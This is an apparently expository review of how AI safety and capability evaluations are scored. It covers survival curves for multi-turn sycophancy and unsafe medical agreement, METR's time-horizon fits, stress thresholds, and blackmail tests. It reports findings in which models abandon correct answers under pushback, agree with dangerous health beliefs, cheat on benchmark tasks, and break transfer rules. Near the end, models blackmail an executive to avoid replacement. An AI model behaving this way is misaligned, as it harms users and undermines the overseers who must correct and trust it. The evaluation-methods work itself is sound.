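The median first-failure turn is the first turn at which the curve falls to 0.5 or below. Here the curve stops at 0.64, so the correct entry is "median not reached by turn 3, the last turn observed".

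*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) describes a test in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one at the end. The paper gives a median of 17.0 steps, but about 82% of the 84,540 runs waited to the end, so the median should have been reported as "not reached". The paper attributes the 17.0 to the runs that ended early, but its own average survival time of 16.47 steps rules that out. With that average, the runs that ended early must have lasted fewer than five steps on average, even if a full run counts as only 19.

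The *restricted mean survival time* is the average number of turns that a run survives, counted up to the test's turn limit. It equals the area under the survival curve up to that limit and exists even when the median does not. Because it depends on the limit, readers can compare two of these averages only if both tests had the same limit.

A plot of the hazard shows when the risk is greatest. Bogdanov and colleagues describe three shapes: low and nearly flat (GPT-4o-mini), high in the first few steps (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite), and high both early and late (Llama 3.1 8B). They sort the models loosely, placing Qwen3-235B under the first shape in one place and the second in another.

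The hazard can fall from turn to turn even if no individual run becomes safer, because the riskier scenarios drop out first. If half the scenarios carry a constant hazard of 50% and the other half 10%, the combined hazard is 30% at turn 1, 24% at turn 2 and 19% at turn 3. Something similar probably happened in the reward test. Some agents had instructions to act as a child or to crave the treat, and the early peak largely disappeared in runs without such instructions.

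### Correct answers abandoned under pushback

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied survival analysis to conversations in which a user disputes a correct answer. It tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on 700 questions from 39 subjects, for a total of 36,951 turns. After a correct first answer, the user challenged the model up to eight times, sometimes asking whether it was sure and sometimes insulting it or claiming expertise. The study treated the first incorrect answer as the event and censored conversations that stayed correct through turn 8.

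The event measured here is inconsistency, not harm. A model that abandons the right answer to an astronomy question has done nothing dangerous, and it might still refuse to help with a weapon however long the user insisted. A safety tester can borrow the method but can't use these turn numbers to estimate when a model would give way to a harmful request.

Li and colleagues report a median of 4.2 turns to failure for high-risk conversations and "7.8+" for low-risk ones. A conversation cannot fail at turn 4.2, so the first figure must come from a fitted or interpolated curve. The second would be clearer as "not reached by turn 8". The definition of "high-risk" is also unclear. The paper describes the high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift, meaning the total change in meaning from each user message to the next, but elsewhere reports that cumulative drift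 protects against failure.

The study's main aim was to predict failures, and it compared three kinds of survival model. A Cox model multiplies a shared baseline hazard by a factor for each feature of the conversation:

$$h_i(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x_i(t)}.$$

The factor $e^{\beta}$ is the *hazard ratio* for a one-unit increase in the feature $x$. In an accelerated failure time model, features instead stretch or shrink the time to failure. A random survival forest averages many decision trees.

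| Model | Ranking (C-index, higher is better) | Prediction error (Brier score, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Cox, basic | 0.861 | 0.344 |
| Cox, with separate drift effects for each AI model | 0.868 | 0.343 |
| Accelerated failure time (Weibull) | 0.874 | 0.180 |
| The same, with separate drift effects | 0.869 | 0.175 |
| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.190 |

The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of conversations whose order of failure the model predicts correctly, so random guessing scores 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of survival and the actual outcome, coded as 1 for survival and 0 for failure.

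Li and colleagues conclude that accelerated failure time models are better than Cox models, but the two differ little in how well they rank conversations. The Cox models' prediction error was above 0.25, the score for always predicting 50%. Since they rank conversations well, something probably went wrong in turning their rankings into probabilities. The scores at turn 8 are also odd, because one accelerated failure time model has an error of 0.000. This could happen if the scoring left out conversations that reached turn 8 without failing, since only failures would then remain to predict.

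The Cox model assumes *proportional hazards*: a feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every turn. Li and colleagues tested this assumption and found that it does not hold for prompt-to-prompt drift, the change in meaning between one user message and the next (p = 0.032 in the basic model and 0.021 in the larger one). For GPT-4o, the estimated hazard ratio for this drift is about 4.7. If the true ratio were 8 in the early turns and 1 in the late ones, a single ratio between them would be wrong for every turn, and a longer test would produce a different one. Li and colleagues therefore treat their hazard ratios as descriptive averages. A safety report with the same problem could give separate ratios for early and late turns, or plot both survival curves.

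The drift result is also hard to interpret because the challenges come from only eight templates, so the drift between two messages depends largely on which template follows which. The statistical models have no separate variable for the kind of challenge, so the apparent effect of changing the subject abruptly may be an effect of particular challenges.

### Unsafe medical advice over five turns

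*MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested models on medical advice, where giving way can injure somebody. In each of its 600 scripted cases, a patient holds a dangerous belief, for instance that antibiotics will cure a viral infection or that stroke symptoms can wait. The patient states the belief at turn 1 and argues for it in four more messages. A physician checked the expected safe answer for every case.

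Twenty models were tested on every case under four prompts, which produced 48,000 conversations and 240,000 answers. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, labelled each answer as safe, unsafe agreement or ambiguous. In the table below, the figures for unsafe answers at each turn are published, and the hazard and survival columns are calculated from the published counts of conversations with each failure pattern.

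| Turn | Patient's message | Unsafe answers at this turn | Hazard of a first unsafe answer | No unsafe answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | States the belief | 5.9% | 5.9% | 94.1% |
| 2 | Cites own experience | 58.5% | 56.6% | 40.8% |
| 3 | Cites friends and family | 39.0% | 16.8% | 34.0% |
| 4 | Cites articles or videos | 73.4% | 44.3% | 18.9% |
| 5 | Demands agreement | 75.7% | 30.5% | 13.2% |

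The rate of unsafe answers per turn falls from 58.5% to 39.0% at turn 3, which looks like a recovery. The survival curve, which shows the share of conversations with no unsafe answer so far, cannot show a recovery because it cannot rise. It has dropped to 34.0% by turn 3, so about two thirds of the conversations had contained an unsafe answer by then. In 27% of all conversations, the model had given an unsafe answer earlier but not at turn 3. In 18.3%, the unsafe answers came at turns 2, 4 and 5 only. A first-failure curve records such a conversation as a failure at turn 2 and leaves out the later turns.

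Few models went back to safe advice at turn 3. The share of safe answers fell from 19.9% to about 15%, while ambiguous answers rose to 46.3%. Counting ambiguous answers separately also shows differences between models that a two-way split into unsafe and not unsafe would hide. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B had almost the same rate of unsafe agreement (34.7% and 34.9%), but only 29.0% of Llama's answers were safe, against 47.7% of GPT-OSS's.

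The rate per turn is highest at turn 5, although the hazard is lower than at turn 4. Most conversations had already failed by then, and about 86% of those had another unsafe answer at turn 5, compared with 30.5% of the conversations that had been safe until then. Earlier agreement may make later agreement more likely, but the figures combine 20 models, and the weaker ones would fail repeatedly anyway. The script is also somewhat artificial, because the patient keeps arguing even after the model has agreed.

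The first-failure curve is the right measure when a single unsafe answer is enough to cause harm, such as advice to stay at home with stroke symptoms. The failure rate per turn better shows whether a model corrects itself and what the patient hears last. A report on a long conversation should normally include both.

Joy and Farhan also report a "Turn of Flip", the average number of turns before the first unsafe answer, with conversations that have none counted as 5. Over all models it is 2.01, which equals the sum of the survival column (0.941 + 0.408 + 0.340 + 0.189 + 0.132), so it is a restricted mean survival time.

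The median first-failure turn can be unstable even with plenty of data. GPT-5.4-Mini, the most robust model in the test, gave at least one unsafe answer in 50.3% of its conversations (95% interval 43.9% to 57.2%), so its median is turn 5. A different selection of cases could easily have put that percentage below 50%, and the median would then have been "not reached".

Joy and Farhan computed this interval with a clustered bootstrap. They repeatedly drew new sets of topics and cases from their data, keeping all the answers to a case together, and recalculated the rate each time. The overall rate of unsafe agreement is 50.5%, with an interval of 48.3% to 52.5%. Treating all 240,000 answers as independent would have given an interval about a tenth as wide.

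Mistakes by the judge model accumulate in a first-failure curve. If the judge wrongly marked 5% of safe answers as unsafe, a model that answered safely at all five turns would appear to fail in $1-0.95^5 \approx 23\%$ of conversations. Two human annotators and the judge agreed on 92.5% of labels on average, but this check covered only 100 conversations from one model. A second judge model also labelled the answers of five Qwen models. It agreed with the first judge on 82% to 91% of the unsafe labels and placed the first failure slightly earlier for all five models.

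### Type of pressure, strength and position

The appeal to personal experience always comes at turn 2, right after a turn without pressure, and the later messages are deliberately more forceful. The type of argument, its force and its position all change together, so the five rates cannot show which of them matters. The jump at turn 2 therefore does not establish that personal experience is the most persuasive argument. PropensityBench, which also raises the pressure over a conversation, has the same problem.

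Joy and Farhan reran six models with the four pressure messages in random order. Unsafe agreement fell for five models (from 52.4% to 44.6% for GPT-OSS-20B, for example) and rose from 43.0% to 48.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. The order of the messages therefore affects how often models fail, but failure rates are high even without the original order.

The number of switches between unsafe and other answers fell for all six models when the messages were shuffled. If only position mattered, shuffling would have left that number unchanged, so the type, force or sequence of the messages probably matters too. The published comparison gives totals for each model, but a table of unsafe answers by message type and position would come much closer to separating their effects.

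### Refusals and early endings

A run can also end because the agent refuses for good, closes the conversation or hands the task to a human. Such an ending is a *competing outcome*, meaning that the failure can no longer occur in that run. Treating it as censoring assumes that agents that left would, had they stayed, have failed as often as those that did stay. That is doubtful, because the agents that leave are probably more cautious.

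Suppose that the ten runs in the worked example ended because the agent closed the conversation. The Kaplan–Meier estimate still implies that 36% of runs fail by turn 3. In fact 16 of 50 runs failed (32%), the agent closed 20%, and 48% were still going. The *cumulative incidence* gives the share that actually failed. With $G(u)$ for the share of runs still going just before turn $u$,

$$F(t)=\sum_{u \le t} G(u)\,\frac{d_u}{n_u} = 1 \times \frac{5}{50} + 0.90 \times \frac{5}{45} + 0.60 \times \frac{6}{30} = 0.32.$$

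The Kaplan–Meier failure rate can be much higher than the cumulative incidence. If an agent closed 40 of 50 conversations after turn 1 and then failed in 5 of the other 10 at turn 2, the Kaplan–Meier method would give a failure rate of 50%, while the cumulative incidence, which is the share of all 50 conversations that failed in the test, would be 10%. If users can open a new conversation and try again, the tester should include such restarts in the test instead of estimating their effect from the runs that continued.

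If a refusal leaves the conversation open, the model can still give way later, so the run should stay in the denominator. PropensityBench does this when an agent gives up and receives the next message.

Technical endings can also be related to whether the model fails. A content filter is most likely to stop a run just as the model begins to produce something harmful, and only long runs exceed the model's memory limit. Testers should log why each run ended and show how much the lost runs could change the result. In the example, survival at turn 3 would be 0.48 if all ten interrupted runs had failed by then and 0.68 if none had. In the worse case, the median turn of failure would be turn 3.

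In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to resist harmful requests spread over several turns. They defined failure as the first answer with a safety score below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. Under their published scoring instructions, a bare refusal scores 0, so a model that only refuses counts as having failed. The trained model's ten-turn survival was 0.80 with a cut-off of 0, 0.71 with a cut-off of 2 and 0.42 with a cut-off of 3.

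Their dialogues also vary in length from 1 to 10 turns, and fewer than half have seven or more. The Kaplan–Meier curve treats a five-turn dialogue as if it would have continued like the longer ones, although the harmful request in its script may already have been made. Before the training, the smaller of the two main models gave an unsafe answer in 82% of dialogues and failed at the last turn in 56%, while its curve implies that 94% would fail by turn 8. Different cut-offs may explain part of the gap between 82% and 94%. Printing the number of dialogues still at risk under each turn of the curve would show readers how few support its later part.

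## METR's time horizon: a threshold read off a fitted curve

Testers find a first-failure turn by following individual runs. They can instead measure the failure rate at several stress levels, fit a curve to the rates and report the level at which the curve crosses 50%. The best-known number of this kind, the *time horizon*, measures capability rather than behaviour. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, calculates it from how often AI agents succeed at tasks of different lengths. Testers can apply the same method to safety by replacing task lengths with stress levels and successes with failures, but the weaknesses that METR and its critics have found in the method also apply there.

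### From task times to a curve

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of its latest measurements, defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent has a predicted 50% chance of success. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to complete the task, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster.

METR first times contractors with experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity as they do a task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For two people who need 2 and 8 hours, this is $\sqrt{2 \times 8} = 4$ hours. If nobody has finished the task, a researcher estimates how long it would take a person. The AI agent then attempts the task, usually six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating and can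 change the mark.

The next step is to fit a logistic curve to each AI model's results. In March 2026, METR published an analysis of its own method that gives the chance of success at a task of length $t$ as

$$p(t) = \sigma\bigl(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\bigr) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

At $t = h$ the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the length divides the odds of success by $2^{\beta}$, so a slope of 1 halves the odds and a slope of 0.6 divides them by about 1.5.

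METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most probable. With $S_t$ for the share of successful attempts at a task and $w_t$ for the task's weight, they maximise

$$\sum_{\text{tasks}} w_t\bigl[S_t \ln p(t) + (1-S_t)\ln(1-p(t))\bigr].$$

METR weights the tasks because many of them are similar. The collection has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, and each task's weight is one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated ones.

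### The slope and the 80% horizon

The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate $p$. Rearranging the formula gives $(t/h)^{\beta} = 1/p - 1$, and so

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For 80% success, the bracketed term is 1/4. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 80% horizon is $12 \times (1/4)^{1/0.6} \approx 1.2$ hours with a slope of 0.6, and about 2.1 hours with a slope of 0.8.

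These gaps are realistic. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.58. The 50% figure was a record, but the 80% figure was about the same as for older models, so a reader who saw only one of them would misjudge how much had changed.

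The formula also makes the ratio of the 20% horizon to $h$ equal to the ratio of $h$ to the 80% horizon. With $h = 12$ hours and a slope of 0.6, the 20% horizon would be about 121 hours, although no task in the collection takes more than 30. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors, replying to critics for METR, concedes that the 20% and 80% horizons are not independent estimates. An agent that gets better at very long tasks can even end up with a lower 80% horizon, because its new successes flatten the whole curve.

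A safety test runs a similar risk if it measures how often an agent fails under heavy pressure and uses the formula to estimate the rate under mild pressure. The mild end usually matters more for release decisions. Most developers would never accept an agent that misbehaves in half its runs, so they will want to know the stress level at which it fails in 1% or 5% of them. METR's author considers the equivalent capability measure, a 99% horizon, impossible to fit with present data. Fitting it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could reach 99%, and every agent's 99% horizon would be zero.

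### Uncertainty over families, tasks and attempts

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a *hierarchical bootstrap*. In each round, it draws task families at random, with replacement, until it has as many as in the original collection. It then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task in the same way. METR recalculates the weights, fits the curve to the redrawn data and records the new horizon. After many rounds, the interval spans the middle 95% of the horizons.

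A safety tester can do the same with scenario families, scenarios and runs. The result would include the uncertainty from the choice of scenarios, which the ± in PropensityBench leaves out.

The intervals are wide. The first interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and METR's author writes that he does not know whether the true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model of February 2026, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because the agent solved some of the hardest tasks, so the results do little to limit the horizon from above.

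Adding tasks in the right range of lengths helps narrow the interval around the estimate. In January 2026, METR replaced its collection of 170 tasks with one of 228, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

The change of tasks also moved the horizons. GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. The horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, just below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A bootstrap resamples only the existing tasks, so its interval doesn't account for a change in the kind of task. A 50% point for unsafe behaviour would have the same limitation, so a report needs to state the version of the scenario set alongside it.

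### What moved one model from 12 hours to 7

METR's March 2026 analysis followed the discovery of a mistake in the fitting procedure. The procedure penalised steep slopes, a common technique called regularisation, and this made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. METR then tried other changes to the data and the curve, focusing mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

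| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected standard fit | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h | over 2 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

(The 80% figures in the first and third rows follow from the percentage changes that METR published.)

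Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a human only seconds or minutes. For the second row, METR replaced all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were better than the real ones.

This happens because a steep logistic curve assigns almost no probability to failures on easy tasks. With a horizon of 12 hours, a one-minute task has a 0.2% chance of failure if the slope is 0.95 and a 1.9% chance if it is 0.6. Because such failures are about ten times as probable under the flatter curve, a few of them are enough to flatten the whole fit. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. If the agent succeeds at 70% of four-hour tasks, for example, a curve through that point reaches 50% at about 10 hours with a slope of 0.95 and at about 16 hours with a slope of 0.6. The published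 horizons imply that the edit changed the slope by about this much.

In a safety test, an agent that sometimes does the forbidden thing at zero pressure because it has misread the task could cause the same distortion. Those few failures would flatten the curve and move the 50% point, although they have nothing to do with pressure. One remedy is to give the curve a floor, a minimum failure rate that is the same at every level of pressure. METR tried the equivalent for capability tests, a ceiling that limits success to 99.5% even on trivial tasks.

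The third row leaves out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, since these may have been in a model's training data. For most models, this changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, and METR traced nearly all of the drop to a handful of public machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. It is more likely that the model is good at this kind of work, but in that case four tasks account for several hours of its horizon.

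The last two rows deal with errors in the task lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. Humans have completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions. Because the lengths are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be overestimates, which inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models. To correct for this, METR added more noise, measured how the horizon changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This put Claude Opus 4.6 at 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR cannot rule out a true correction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

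METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its task lengths, although survival analysis could handle them as censored runs. METR's author expects that including them would increase the measured lengths, but he defends leaving them out, arguing that people often gave up for unrelated reasons.

Task length is measured in units of time, and two laboratories could check each other's timings. Stress levels usually have no measured scale. PropensityBench set its level 8 by judgement when designing the messages, so the decimal in a 50% point of "level 8.3" would mean very little.

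### Objections to the curve and to the tasks

Critics have questioned whether a logistic curve fits the data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, succeeded at about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long in METR's original collection, but its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it solved none of the six or so tasks between two and four hours long, which pulled the curve down.

METR's author agrees that a more flexible curve would be better in principle, but defends the logistic curve on the grounds that it is easy to understand and that there are too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters. METR later tried about ten alternatives, including curves with no fixed formula. For recent models, reasonable choices lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The results mostly stayed within the published intervals.

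METR also tested how well each curve predicted results for tasks left out of the fit, leaving out one task family at a time. A logistic curve with one slope for all AI models was the most accurate, apparently because separate slopes added more noise than information. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so reporting both adds nothing to a comparison between models. A safety tester with few runs at each stress level could also try a shared slope, although some agents may really be more sensitive to pressure than others.

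*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted the more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for an AI depends on the time the task takes a human, whereas METR assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The estimated relationship was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates also predicted results better than METR's did, and he recommends reading any time horizon together with plots that check the assumptions behind it.

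On a pressure scale, a flat stretch would mean several levels are equally hard for the agents. A 50% point in such a stretch could move by three or four levels after a trivial change in the data. A plot of the observed rate at each level would make the flat stretch obvious.

Other objections concern the 50% threshold and the choice of tasks. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% a low bar that has no bearing on reliability. A METR author accepts that people cannot hand over every task shorter than the horizon, since some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR partly agrees, describing its tasks as cleaner than real work and the humans as people without prior knowledge of the project. It also reports that horizons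 differ between fields by orders of magnitude and are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

Data from real work support the critics on this point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks inside the company rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take humans two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. Both rates are still below 50%, at task lengths well under METR's horizons for the best models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. METR's figures and OpenAI's can both be right, because the 50% point depends on the tasks used to measure it.

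OpenAI's presentation also avoids the curve. It reports a separate rate for each of two ranges of length. This requires no assumption about slope, and readers can see where the data end. However, the ranges are broad, and the figures are harder to condense into a trend.

METR has since updated its tests, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but agents remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. For instance, METR asked agents to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

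### The end of the task set and the treatment of cheating

To locate a 50% point, a tester needs both tasks that the agent usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. By the spring of 2026, METR was running out of tasks that agents usually failed. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it gave the model's horizon as at least 16 hours and put a notice on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

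A lower limit is the right form for the result when an agent still succeeds more than half the time at the longest tasks, because any exact figure above that limit comes from the fitted curve. The result is similar to a censored run, or a median that the survival curve has not reached by the last turn. Marcus correctly points out that the same tasks still leave room for improvement at 80% success, so a tester who cannot locate the 50% point may be able to report another point that lies within the range tested.

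At this end of the scale, the time horizon can depend heavily on the formula. In June 2026, METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the agent cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust. Presumably, the lowest figure counts cheating runs as failures, the middle one leaves them out and the highest counts them as successes.

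In a rough calculation with a slope of 0.6, a horizon of 11.3 hours corresponds to a 52% chance of success at a ten-hour task, a horizon of 71 hours to 76%, and one of 270 hours to 88%. The horizon grows 24-fold while the success rate rises by 36 percentage points. These percentages are only illustrative, because the real slope would also change with the scoring rule, but they show why success rates at task lengths that METR tested are easier to interpret than a horizon of 270 hours.

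Safety testers face similar choices, such as whether to count it as unsafe when an agent tries to use a forbidden tool and fails, or breaks a rule by misunderstanding it. When the 50% point is near the end of a stress scale, that decision can move it by more than the width of the scale. A report should give the threshold under each defensible scoring rule, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, and replace every value outside the tested range with "above level 12" or "below level 0".

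### A crossing point without a step

A fitted curve crosses 50% somewhere whether behaviour changes abruptly or gradually, so a threshold read off the curve cannot establish that the change is abrupt, though people often take it to mean that. Suppose a tester gives three agents 50 runs at each of six stress levels and fits a logistic curve to the number of failures. The curve uses the stress levels directly, not their logarithms, because they already form a scale.

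| Agent | Level 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Fitted slope | Fitted 50% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| B | 5 | 11 | 20 | 30 | 39 | 45 | 0.86 | 2.5 |
| C | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 0.11 | about 13 |

Agents A and B have the same 50% point. Agent A changes suddenly there, so the advice to stay at level 2 or below would be useful. Agent B gets steadily worse from the start and already fails in 40% of runs at level 2. Agent C never fails in more than 30% of runs, but the formula still returns a crossing point, at a level that does not exist. The 95% interval for agent C's slope runs from about −0.05 to 0.26. This includes zero, so the data are compatible with no crossing at any level.

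The logistic curve also fits agent A's results poorly. It predicts failure in 24% of runs at level 2, but the agent failed in 4%. Plotting the observed rates with the curve would make this obvious.

The *Akaike information criterion* (AIC) is one formal way to compare the smooth curve with a model that contains a step. It equals $2k - 2\ln L$, where $k$ is the number of parameters and $L$ is the probability of the data under the fitted model. Lower values are better, and the $2k$ term penalises extra parameters. For agent A, a model with one failure rate up to level 2 and another from level 3 has an AIC about 42 points lower than the logistic curve's. For agent B, the step model's AIC is about 28 points higher. The AIC comparison therefore separates two agents that can't be distinguished by their 50% points.

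A smooth curve can hide sudden changes in individual scenarios. METR explains that a 50% horizon does not mean an even chance of success at every task of that length. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each scenario in a safety test had its own breaking point between levels 1 and 10, the average over all scenarios would rise gradually even though each one changed suddenly. To find these sudden changes, a tester has to run the same scenario many times at every level.

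### One study that tested for a step and one that did not

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) tested directly for a threshold. It simulated groups of ten AI agents, all played by Llama 3.3 70B, living in a residential facility under an increasingly coercive authority. It varied the share of agents given an extra instruction to refuse harmful acts and protect others (0%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100%). These shares are ordered, as levels of pressure would be, but they measure the dose of a safety measure. The study ran 1,174 simulations in 16 languages, about 15 for each combination of language and share.

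Fukui calculated two indices from keyword counts. The "collective pathology" index adds private monologue and sexual content and subtracts protective speech. The "dissociation" index adds monologue and protective speech and subtracts sexual content. Before collecting the data for the intermediate shares, he registered a test for a threshold. It compared a straight line with a line that can bend at 50%, and he would accept a threshold if the bent line improved the AIC by more than 2. The improvement was 1.5 for pathology and −1.9 for dissociation, so he found no threshold.

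For dissociation, the bend explained almost nothing. A useless extra parameter worsens the AIC by 2, so this result is about as clear as the test can give. The pathology result is less clear. If the bend added one parameter, an AIC improvement of 1.5 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, which is weak evidence for a bend.

The test also had little chance of finding some kinds of threshold, because it looked only for a change of slope at 50% and was not designed to detect a sudden jump. It combined all 16 languages, although the safety instruction reduced the pathology index in eight of them and raised it or had little effect in the other eight. Thresholds at different shares, or effects in opposite directions, would therefore partly cancel out. Fukui acknowledges that the study may have lacked the power to detect thresholds within single languages. In his earlier experiment with 150 simulations,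 the Japanese pathology index rose most between 80% and 100%, which he attributed to a critical mass of instructed agents. His conclusion that there is "no safe dose" goes further than these data support.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They write that risk is not gradual and that failures appear "only when specific cognitive conditions are crossed". Their agents handled bank transfers with a limit of $1,000 per transaction and a ban on splitting larger sums. Each of two models received 50 requests in each of five categories, once without tools, once with tools in an environment that blocked forbidden transfers, and once with tools in an environment that let them through.

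| Category of request | Llama 3.1, violations with tools | Mistral 7B, violations with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no added stress | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguous wording | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed first | 82% | 57% |
| Claimed authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

These categories have no order. Nobody can say whether an emergency is more or less stressful than ambiguous wording, so there is no scale on which to set a threshold. Llama 3.1 also broke the rules in 63% of baseline requests, and less often under claimed authority or in an emergency. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that failures appear only under special conditions.

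Access to tools has only two settings, so comparing them cannot show whether behaviour changes abruptly or gradually. The difference between them is also partly built into the design, because an agent without tools cannot make a forbidden transfer and its rate is therefore zero. Yu and colleagues could still compare how often the agents gave advice that broke the rules with and without tools. Without tools, Llama 3.1 never gave such advice, and Mistral 7B gave it in up to 18% of requests, depending on the category.

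To test for a threshold, the same bank would need to vary one stressor by degrees. A tester could, for example, write eight versions of each request that describe the transfer more and more plausibly as an internal adjustment, and have people rank them by plausibility without seeing the results. The tester would then run every version many times in fresh conversations and compare how well a smooth curve and a stepped one fit the observed rates. With enough runs, this would show whether the rate at which the agent gives way jumps at a particular wording or rises gradually across the versions.

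## Blackmail and covert-action tests: the difference between two conditions

Many safety tests run the same scenario in two conditions, for example with and without a threat to replace the model, rather than across a scale of stress. They report the difference in failure rate between the two. This condition difference measures an effect if the tester assigns the condition for each run, but it may not if the runs are grouped by something the model does, such as remarking that it is being tested.

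### The blackmail scenario

*Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, a model managing a company's email reads that an executive is having an affair and is about to replace the model. The run counts as a failure if the model threatens to reveal the affair. In other scenarios, the model could leak confidential documents or cancel an emergency alert.

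The researchers varied two things separately: whether the model faced replacement, and whether its assigned goal conflicted with the company's new plans. When both were true, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96% of 100 runs. The Wilson interval is 90% to 98%, but it applies only to further runs of this scenario. The researchers also tested added instructions, such as not to jeopardise human safety, which made harmful acts rarer but did not stop them.

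Hryszko (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, reran a simplified version and changed only a short text at the end of the model's instructions. The neutral text gave facts about the company. The trust text told the model that its colleagues valued its judgement, and the distrust text told it that staff had doubts about AI and that its performance review was near. Each percentage below is the share of 200 runs in which the model used blackmail or another form of coercion.

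| Model | Neutral text | Trust text | Distrust text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.5% | 19.0% | 37.5% |
| Grok-4 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |

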